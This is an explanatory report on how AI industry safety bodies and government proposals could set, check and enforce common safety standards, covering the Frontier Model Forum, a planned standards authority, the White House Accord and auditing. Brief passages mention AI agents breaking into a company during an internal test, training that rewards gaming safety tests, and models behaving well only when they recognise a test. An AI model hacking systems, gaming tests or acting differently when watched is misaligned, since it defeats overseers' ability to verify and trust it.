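# Enforcing common safety standards in industry bodies of AI companies

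## Industry safety bodies in AI and the powers they have now

An industry safety body is an organisation of competing companies that sets or oversees safety standards for its members. Comparable bodies in older industries include the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for American brokerage firms, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, for operators of American nuclear power stations. In AI, the members are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning a second body with a stronger role. In September 2026, six companies signed safety promises at the White House. None of these arrangements has a published penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

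### Why rivals join, and why they are tempted to cheat

AI companies share a reputation because few customers or legislators can tell a careful developer from a careless one. An accident at one company therefore brings suspicion, and perhaps regulation, on all of them. All six signatories to the White House promises agreed that their models will not hack into systems in unintended ways. That wording followed a series of incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

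Companies also lose less by being cautious when their competitors have to be cautious too. A company that spends two extra months testing a model while its competitors do not loses two months of sales, and possibly its lead. In 2026 the White House also told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further, according to 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which cites the American technology news site The Information.

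A less flattering motive is that established companies can write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported both his accusation and OpenAI's confirmation of the talks. Gomez competes with those companies, but his question about who gets to write the rules is fair.

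Once the companies have a common standard (a safety requirement that every member has agreed, or is obliged, to meet), each has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the reputation or safety that the standard brings without bearing the cost of meeting it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose six companies agree on a testing standard that costs each of them 10 units to meet. Each company that meets it adds 3 units of public trust and avoided accidents to every one of the six, itself included. If all six comply, each receives 18 and pays 10, for a net gain of 8 compared with having no standard. If one company then quietly stops testing, it still receives 15 from the efforts of the other five and pays nothing, so its net gain rises to 15. Stopping saves a company 10 and forfeits 3 whatever the others do, but if all six stop for this reason, each ends up with a net gain of zero.

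A penalty removes the temptation when

p × F > c − b

where p is the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach, F is what the penalty costs the company, c is the cost of complying, and b is the benefit that a company draws from its own compliance. In the example c − b is 7. If half of all breaches come to light, the penalty has to cost more than 14. If one in ten does, it has to cost more than 70. Weak checking therefore demands heavy penalties, and no penalty does anything where p is zero.

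Real companies' situation differs somewhat from this. Fear of lawsuits and staff who care about safety both raise b. The reward for releasing a stronger model first raises c, and could raise it a lot in a close race. Companies that deal with one another for years can also enforce an agreement without formal penalties, by threatening to stop complying themselves if another company does. This threat is badly suited to a safety standard, because if five companies respond to one company's skipped tests by skipping their own, the public gets six untested models. Penalizing only the offender avoids this.

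### Setting, checking and punishing

An industry can have safety standards that nobody enforces. For example, a rule might bar companies from selling a model until outside testers have tried to make it break into computer systems. Setting that standard means deciding which models it covers, which tests count and what result is a failure. Checking compliance requires someone other than the team trying to launch the model to see the test records or rerun the tests. Punishing a breach requires someone with the authority to find that the company broke the rule and impose a consequence it would rather avoid.

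Different parties can set standards, check compliance and punish violations, and an industry body can do the first without the other two. A body that only sets standards depends on its members' goodwill. If it also checks compliance but cannot punish violations, it depends on companies being embarrassed by its findings, which works only if people outside the company learn of them.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. In a supervised SRO, a government agency can approve, change or overturn the body's rules and penalties. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. Several people have proposed a supervised SRO for AI. As of early December 2026, AI has no SRO, supervised or unsupervised, based on public evidence.

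### What exists at the end of 2026

Two arrangements are in force and one is planned. The table's sources are the Frontier Model Forum's description of itself, 李 for the planned body, and Infosecurity Magazine for the White House promises.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What they promised | Who checks | Published penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as founders; membership tied to having a "frontier AI model" | To share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | No checker named | None known |
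| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; membership rules undecided | Nothing yet | Accredited outside auditors; the body's own testing role undecided | Not set out |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Each company's own team, its hired auditor and its board | None |

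### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association, registered in the US as a 501(c)(6) non-profit, though it says it does not lobby. Its stated purposes are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on large-scale dangers to the public, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it. Representatives of the member companies sit on the operating board above him, and members' fees fund the Forum.

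That structure suits sharing information among competitors much better than it would suit disciplining them. If the board voted on whether to discipline a member, the voters would be employees of the member's competitors and, unless the member recused itself, its own employees. The body would also be punishing one of the companies that fund it.

For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company's model therefore has to beat those already in common use a year ago, but need not be the best in the world. The Forum chose this threshold to include more companies than the handful at the very front. Because the definition measures capability and the threshold rises as models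 improve, a company that falls far enough behind would stop meeting it, however carefully it behaved. It is not public whether such a company would lose its seat.

The most concrete obligation between members is an agreement of March 2025. All the member firms signed it, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives its current coverage under three heads:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
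- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, with details of who is attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, offensive hacking or acting autonomously.

A member could free-ride by reading other members' warnings while keeping quiet about its own flaws. The temptation presumably varies by category of information. A company loses little by telling its rivals about a hacker who is probably targeting them too. It risks more by reporting that its newest model has a dangerous ability, because that information is commercially sensitive and may draw regulators' attention. The Forum's public account of the agreement mentions no penalty for a member that withholds information and nobody responsible for detecting it.

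The Forum has no known power to expel members. Its public description of its governance contains no rule on suspension or removal, but its bylaws may well include one, as trade associations' bylaws commonly do. Either way, the Forum is not an SRO. It recommends practices and passes on warnings, and a power to remove a member would not by itself amount to enforcing safety rules.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

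The second body had apparently not launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator claimed that it launched in early October, but no established outlet had confirmed this. The companies aimed to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that he wanted it to have government backing, as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire top technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing. According to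 The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing such a body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later.

The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body. According to 李, the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The three companies then went ahead without a government supervisor, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They still describe FINRA as the model, but the comparison fails on the point that matters most for punishment, because FINRA answers to a government agency and SAFA, as planned, would not.

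Nearly all the detail about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the report independently. On that footing, the reported plan gives SAFA four tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
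- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors and audit firms.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group also had not decided how SAFA and the Center would divide the work.

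These tasks consist of setting standards and arranging for others to check compliance. Stan reported that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been specified. Accreditation implies a small sanction, since a body that can accredit an auditor can presumably withdraw the accreditation. That would penalize a careless auditor, but it would not directly penalize a developer that did badly in an audit.

It is harder to see how SAFA could apply its standards to companies that never joined. Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) were not expected to fall under the first round of assessments, but the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products. A private association can bind companies that sign its rules,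 but SAFA has no reported power over those that do not. If the strictest rules fall on the three companies that volunteered, staying outside becomes the easiest way to free-ride.

Critics also worry about what would happen if SAFA did acquire such a hold. Its planners would decide which models need assessment, and so which rivals bear the cost. Some people in the industry feared that this would shut smaller competitors, particularly open-model developers, out of writing the rules. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that new organisations solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes set one up to respond to public worry. The four planned tasks do not really answer that objection, and a published list of penalties would do more to address it.

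The choice of leaders may indicate how independent SAFA would be. People under discussion for its top posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

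### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document at the White House. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence in general.) The Accord commits the signatories to meet regularly and establish safety standards together. An industry safety body might start this way, but the Accord is not strictly one itself, because it is an agreement without an organisation to run it.

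The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The second is an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone below it and makes sure problems are fixed.

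All four layers are accountable only within the company. The company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's own directors. The four commitments do not require the findings to be shared with the other signatories, the government or the public. A diligent board could respond to a bad audit report by, for example, delaying a model. But the other five companies might not hear of the report, and then could not tell whether a competitor was keeping its commitments.

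Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised doubts about enforcement before the Accord's text was out. When it came out, Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explained that in practice this means political, investor and reputational pressure, because the Accord creates no offence, sets no fine and gives the government no new power to block a model. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

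The companies had made voluntary promises at the White House before, in July 2023. Those commitments, listed in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), included internal and external red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its faults. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The Accord adds a government task force that follows up, which the 2023 commitments did not have when they were signed. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October.

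On 3 December the task force and the companies met and agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing their internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord. The White House named SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, although it was xAI that had signed in September. Elon Musk leads both companies.

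The dates are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has announced an auditor by December 31. Their order is a little odd, since the deadline for announcing auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. It is also unclear whether the six companies would share one set of "minimum internal standards" or each write its own, which would not create a common standard. The agreement remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, and no official has announced a consequence for missing a date.

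### Which powers are reported, proposed and unknown

The powers reported to be in use are modest. The Forum can publish recommended practices and circulate warnings. The task force can agree on dates with the companies and ask about progress. A signatory's board can act on an audit, as it could without the Accord.

SAFA's powers to write testing and reporting rules and to accredit auditors are only proposed, as is any power to test models itself. It is unknown whether SAFA could fine, suspend or expel a company, or whether it could discipline individual engineers or executives and who would hear those cases. None of the three arrangements has a published penalty for individuals. A body that depends on three companies for most of its money would also find it very hard to expel one of them.

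The remaining option is punishment from outside. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that because the companies made the Accord's promises in public, an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke them. This is plausible, and it may be the closest thing the Accord has to an enforcement mechanism. But nobody has tried it on these promises, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

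In the same analysis, Cato could not determine who decides whether a company's controls are "robust" (the key term in the first commitment), whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, or whether the government could go beyond financial penalties and shut a company out of markets with tools such as export controls. Cato was concerned that officials with no written limits could punish too freely. The more common concern is that nobody will punish violations at all, and both are reasonable when there are no published rules. Cato also asked what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to sign. Courts might eventually treat the Accord as the industry's customary standard of care and hold the developer to it, but only if someone brought a case.

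## Where a body's power to punish comes from

An AI safety body can punish its members effectively only if a company faces further consequences for refusing to pay a fine or resigning to avoid one. A private body can get this power from a contract with its members, from outside enforcers (buyers, insurers, cloud providers and others who act on its findings), from laws against deceiving customers, or from a statute that forces companies to obey it.

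### A membership contract

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. They can agree to almost any lawful penalty, including fines, extra testing and expulsion. If a member refuses to pay a fine, the body can sue for breach of contract or expel it. But a member can usually resign, and after that the body cannot impose anything new.

This roughly limits penalties to the value of membership, since a company will not accept a larger one. In the invented example of six companies, the penalty had to exceed 70 units if one breach in ten came to light, so membership would have to be worth more than 70 units to each company. A body could raise the limit by holding a deposit from each member or by requiring a year's notice before anyone leaves. No AI body is known to do either.

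The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete benefit is its shared warnings about attacks and dangerous capabilities. These may be very valuable, but withholding them would be a perverse way to punish a careless developer, because it would make that developer easier to hack. Taking away prestige would be a better punishment. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects the official label "Frontier Lab" to carry considerable prestige. It is unclear whether customers would notice if a developer lost the label.

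If a company resigned, the body would also lose access to that company's models. Outside testers now see a model only if its developer agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A contract could require members to give ongoing access, but a member that expected a bad result could leave and shut the testers out.

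### Buyers, insurers and cloud providers

Outside enforcers can reach companies that never joined the body. A bank might refuse to buy models from a developer that failed an audit, an insurer might refuse to cover it, and a cloud provider might stop hosting it. The developer then has to comply or find a less demanding customer, insurer or host, so the threat is strongest where there are few alternatives. Cloud hosting looks promising because few companies have enough computing power to serve a frontier model to millions of people. However, Google and Microsoft are large cloud providers as well as AI developers, so they would often be enforcing the rules against competitors.

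Insurers have no such conflict, but their record is mixed. Thomas (2026) noted in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion. The US government provides further nuclear cover because private insurers struggle with true catastrophes. In cybersecurity, insurers made their customers safer after decades of failure, mostly by getting them to install updates on time and require more than a password at login. An AI insurer could probably insist on comparable basics. It is much less likely to know whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, so it would have to rely on the safety body's finding.

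### Public promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's authority over broken promises comes from a federal ban on deceptive commercial practices. Roughly, a company deceives its customers if it makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. The ban applies whether or not the company belongs to an industry body. If a developer advertises that outside auditors test every model before release, and then releases one they haven't tested, the FTC could bring a case. If the developer advertised that it met a common standard, a safety body's finding that it did not would be useful evidence.

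The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and the company faces heavy penalties if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. A developer could therefore mislead customers about the safety testing of one release before facing a large fine.

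A company can also avoid liability by promising less. Proving that a company skipped a test it had described in detail is much easier than proving that a signatory of the White House Accord lacks "robust" controls, so fear of the FTC gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Companies can also withdraw a promise openly, and consumer-protection law can do very little about it. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models in early 2026, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead", as Thomas recounted.

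Politics could also discourage the FTC from enforcing the Accord. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case concerning an FTC commissioner, to show that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The FTC would be suing companies over promises they made at the White House, and the president could dismiss its commissioners for doing so.

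Congress could instead make the promises binding. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous three years. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and would not need to show that anyone had been misled. Developers would still write their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. They could also amend them, but would have to publish a justification for any major change within 30 days.

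The bill has sponsors from both parties and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The federal proposals had not become law by late November. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several states that acted before Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

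### A statute: the electricity grid

A statute can bind companies that would never have volunteered. American brokerage firms, for example, must belong to FINRA to trade securities. Expulsion can therefore put a firm out of the securities business, as the Cato Institute noted, and so can resignation.

Congress can pass authority down to a private body, as it has with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. Suppose a utility has let trees grow too close to a high-voltage line.

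1. **Congress.** In 2005, Congress added a section to the Federal Power Act that makes reliability standards binding on the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid. The utility has to obey because it owns the line.
2. **The supervisor.** The same section puts the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, in charge of choosing and overseeing one private organisation to write the standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. A standard on trees binds the utility only once FERC has approved it, and FERC can send a draft back.
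3. **The private body.** NERC, or a regional organisation working under it, investigates the utility and gives it a chance to be heard. If it finds a violation, it sets a penalty and files the record with FERC.
4. **The company.** The utility has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. The penalty can take effect from the 31st day after filing. FERC can change it or set it aside.

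FERC can also penalise the utility without waiting for NERC. Membership of NERC is voluntary, so the utility could resign, but it would still have to comply with the standards until it sold the line. Likewise, an AI statute could impose duties on any company that trains or sells a frontier model, whether or not it joins the industry body. An AI developer would find it easier to escape these duties, though, because it can train its next model in another country, while a utility cannot move its power lines abroad.

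FERC, which supervises NERC, can order it to propose a standard on a particular matter but cannot write the standard itself. Thomas argued that FERC also has no way to impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. That may slightly overstate the problem, because the statute directs FERC to act against NERC if NERC disobeys an order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has more control over FINRA, since it can add to FINRA's rules or delete them.

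### The 2026 proposals

Four proposals from 2026 borrow from FINRA. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in June. Thomas published the most detailed proposal in July, building on his April article, and Hassabis published his essay the same month. The fourth plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, is known mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg.

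| Proposal | Who would be covered | Supervisor | Consequences named | Supervisor's power to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, plus companies designated case by case | An enlarged Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Extra testing and stricter monitoring from the body; suspensions and substantial fines from the supervisor | Can write a rule if the body fails to, and can punish members directly |
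| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach benchmark scores set by the body | Federal, agency not named | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails its assessment | Not set out |
| Google | Developers of frontier models, with 10²⁶ operations as a possible first test | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | None | Not set out |
| Treasury-backed plan | Not reported | SEC | Not reported | Unclear |

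The "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model. A developer can count them in advance, so it knows before training whether it will be covered. But the count is a poor guide to what the model can do, and Google calls it both too broad and too narrow as a measure of risk. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they aren't available until the model exists, and a developer might train a model to score just below the threshold. Thomas and Google would both start with the count and later replace it with a test of capability.

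They disagree about who should write that test. Google would leave it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, or to the FARO itself, and Hassabis would leave it to his standards body. Thomas would reserve it for the supervisor, because existing members have an interest in where the threshold is set. A low threshold would make small competitors pay for compliance, and a high one would deny them a vote on the rules. His argument seems right, especially for a body whose first members would be three or four of the largest developers.

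Thomas's view on penalties appears to have shifted. In April he imagined the Frontier Model Forum becoming the official body, with power to suspend a model and impose fines backed by federal law. By July he expected the body to handle examinations and lighter sanctions, and the supervisor to save its smaller budget for major violations. Either could act against a member. The supervisor could also punish the body for neglecting its duties and give it a deadline to propose a rule on a particular topic. He hopes the body would usually act first, because its members would rather write the rule themselves than have the government do it.

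The SEC's history suggests that a supervisor's reserve powers tend to grow. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's powers over these bodies in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, and the Cato Institute expects the same to happen with an AI body that has broad powers. It would prefer several specialised bodies, for instance one on cyber risk and another on biological risk, each answering to an existing agency. These bodies would test and audit, while the agency would either impose any sanction or suspension itself or promptly review it before it took effect. NERC's penalties already work somewhat like this, since they cannot take effect for a month after filing.

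Under Hassabis's plan, the body would begin with no power to punish. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and a company that refused would lose only goodwill. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the US. The plan includes no milder penalty for lesser violations, such as submitting paperwork late. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to skip the voluntary stage and give a federal agency the power to block releases from the first day.

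Google's paper is less clear about penalties. Each developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published framework, and before a major release it would attest to the FARO that it had done so. The paper describes its model organisations as writing "binding rules", but it names no penalty for a false attestation or a failed audit. Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits voluntary. The paper's model organisations also differ in their powers. They include NERC and FINRA, which can penalise companies under federal law, and the American Medical Association, which cannot take away a doctor's licence because that power belongs to state medical boards.

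The White House was reviewing the Treasury-backed plan in July, and Trump had not yet seen it. Eastland and Cook could not find out which tests it involved, who would pay or what the SEC would do. The SEC has supervised private regulators for decades, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies at the time, and Thomas doubts that the agency could judge a cyber or biological threat. It is unclear whether this plan led to the draft executive order that later stalled.

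### Verification bodies in California and Congress

Lawmakers have also considered licensing independent auditors to check developers, instead of giving power to an industry body. California enacted a version of this in September 2026 as SB 813. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" and when it will suspend or end a designation. The grounds for suspending or ending one must cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses, among other failings.

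Under the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), only verifiers, who audit developers, have a designation they can lose. Developers can operate in California without hiring a verifier or undergoing an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer whose verifier lost its designation would therefore probably have somewhat weaker evidence in court and might face awkward questions from customers, but the state would not penalise it.

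Losing certification would have hurt developers more under an earlier version of the bill. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification might have protected them in lawsuits over their models. The legislature removed that protection, which would have given a private body something valuable to take away. Some advocates of private governance would go further and let the government decertify a whole body after one member's safety lapse, so that every member lost its protection at once. That would give members a strong reason to watch each other, but it would also punish the careful ones.

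The federal bill is compulsory, but only for the biggest companies. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was addressing any problems, and the verifier another 7 to judge whether that was enough. The developer would then have to publish the report, with limited redactions.

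The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives developers no certificate that a verifier could withdraw. A developer would pay up to $1 million a day for failing to retain a verifier, denying it access or withholding a required report. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the department's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the department revoked a verifier's licence, the developer would have to find another verifier or risk the daily fines. Finding one might be difficult if only two or three existed.

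The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its recommendations. This is a sensible incentive against lenient reports, since the developer pays the verifier.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could order the developer to suspend the model, including any use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison. These orders would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over such a risk. If that risk were the reason for acting,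 the government could no longer use export controls to make a company disable a model, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Starting before Congress acts

A full version of Thomas's plan needs a statute, but he thinks the president could start without one. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry for national defence, allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and protect them from antitrust liability. AI developers could use such an agreement to form a provisional body, which would write testing guidelines and send them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for approval. Federal agencies would then buy AI only from companies that complied.

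This combines a membership contract with a very large buyer, the federal government. A developer that refused to join could still sell to everyone else, so the pressure to join would depend on how much it wanted government work. Companies that joined early would also help write rules that Congress might later adopt, which may be the bigger attraction. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could fit into this arrangement, but based on current reports, it has neither the president's sponsorship nor a promise that agencies will follow its standards when they buy AI.

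### Foreign and open-weight developers

Some of the developers people worry about would stay outside all of these schemes. A Chinese company with no American office or assets can ignore an American fine. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no regulator can recall the copies. If the rules made American models slower or more expensive, some customers would switch to models that nobody had tested. People were already worried about this in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the leading American systems. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

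Hassabis says his framework could cover every frontier model, open or closed, whatever its country of origin, but this does not explain how to make developers comply. Thomas would keep foreign companies out of the body, because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He would instead regulate American cloud providers and resellers, which could not offer a closed foreign model until the body had certified the version sold in the US.

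The supervisor would keep a public register of open-weight models that had passed tests, at public expense. A business could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on the register, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

These measures would work reasonably well on a hospital or a bank, which has lawyers and something to lose, but would do little about a hacker running a downloaded model at home. Thomas concedes that no scheme can stop a determined user, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That is probably true of everyday harms such as faulty software. The argument is much less reassuring for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a few determined users are the main concern.

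For the longer term, Google suggests reciprocity agreements under which other governments would accept models the American body had verified. Thomas reads this as a system in which each country tests its own companies and the others recognise the results. Such a system would suit allies with their own testing bodies, but it would require China and the US to trust each other's tests.

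## How breaches are found

Even an industry body backed by statute can punish only the breaches it discovers, and breaches of AI safety rules can be very hard to detect from outside the company. A broker's client eventually notices missing money, but a developer's customers will probably never know about a skipped safety test if nothing goes wrong. The body therefore needs access to the company's records or help from someone who works there.

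### From a signal to a finding

No AI industry body has published an investigation procedure. Thomas noted that the 2026 proposals do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a finding. Bodies in older industries follow roughly the steps below. Suppose a common standard requires outsiders to test a model's hacking ability before the developer's staff use it, but a developer lets its engineers use a new model for six weeks before any outsider tests it.

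1. The body receives a signal. During a routine audit, someone may notice that the engineers' first use of the model came before the test. The company may report an incident that the model caused in those six weeks. A rival or an employee may also complain.
2. Investigators demand documents, such as access logs, the testing schedule and messages about when to start using the model. They ask for the original logs, because a summary would contain only what the company chose to put in it.
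3. Investigators interview the engineers and the manager who gave them access. The logs show when people used the model, but the interviews may show whether the manager overlooked the rule or ignored it.
4. Investigators write a finding that sets out which rule the company broke, what the evidence is and how serious the breach was.
5. The company replies by a deadline. It might argue that the six weeks were a limited trial outside the rule, or accept the finding and offer a remedy. Investigators then drop, change or confirm the finding. If the company still disagrees, someone else has to decide the case.

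Thomas would send contested findings to a settlement process that aims to fix the problem, and keep formal hearings for rare cases. He would also separate the staff who investigate from those who design the tests.

Routine audits don't depend on complaints, but a developer can release several models between annual audits. Rivals have a strong motive to complain, but also to exaggerate, and they can rarely see how another company uses a model internally. Employees see the most, but they also take the greatest risk if they speak up. A company could report its own incident within days, but it may decide not to.

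### What an auditor would need to see

| Records | Breaches they could reveal | How a company could hide or shape them |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Training that rewarded a model for gaming its safety tests | Show only the finished model, or a summary of the training |
| Evaluation records | Skipped or failed tests | Repeat a test until the model passes and hand over the last result |
| Internal deployments | Staff or automated agents using an untested model | Describe wide use as a limited trial |
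| Incident logs | Unreported break-ins, or warnings that nobody acted on | Classify an incident as minor, or discuss it only through lawyers |

Thomas would include models that a developer builds only for its own use. This seems essential because the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

AI auditors also have to judge whether a model is behaving well because it recognises a test, a problem that financial auditors don't have. For this they need more than the public version of the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model generates while working through a problem) and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.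 A company with this approval right could suppress a bad finding, whether or not OpenAI has done so.

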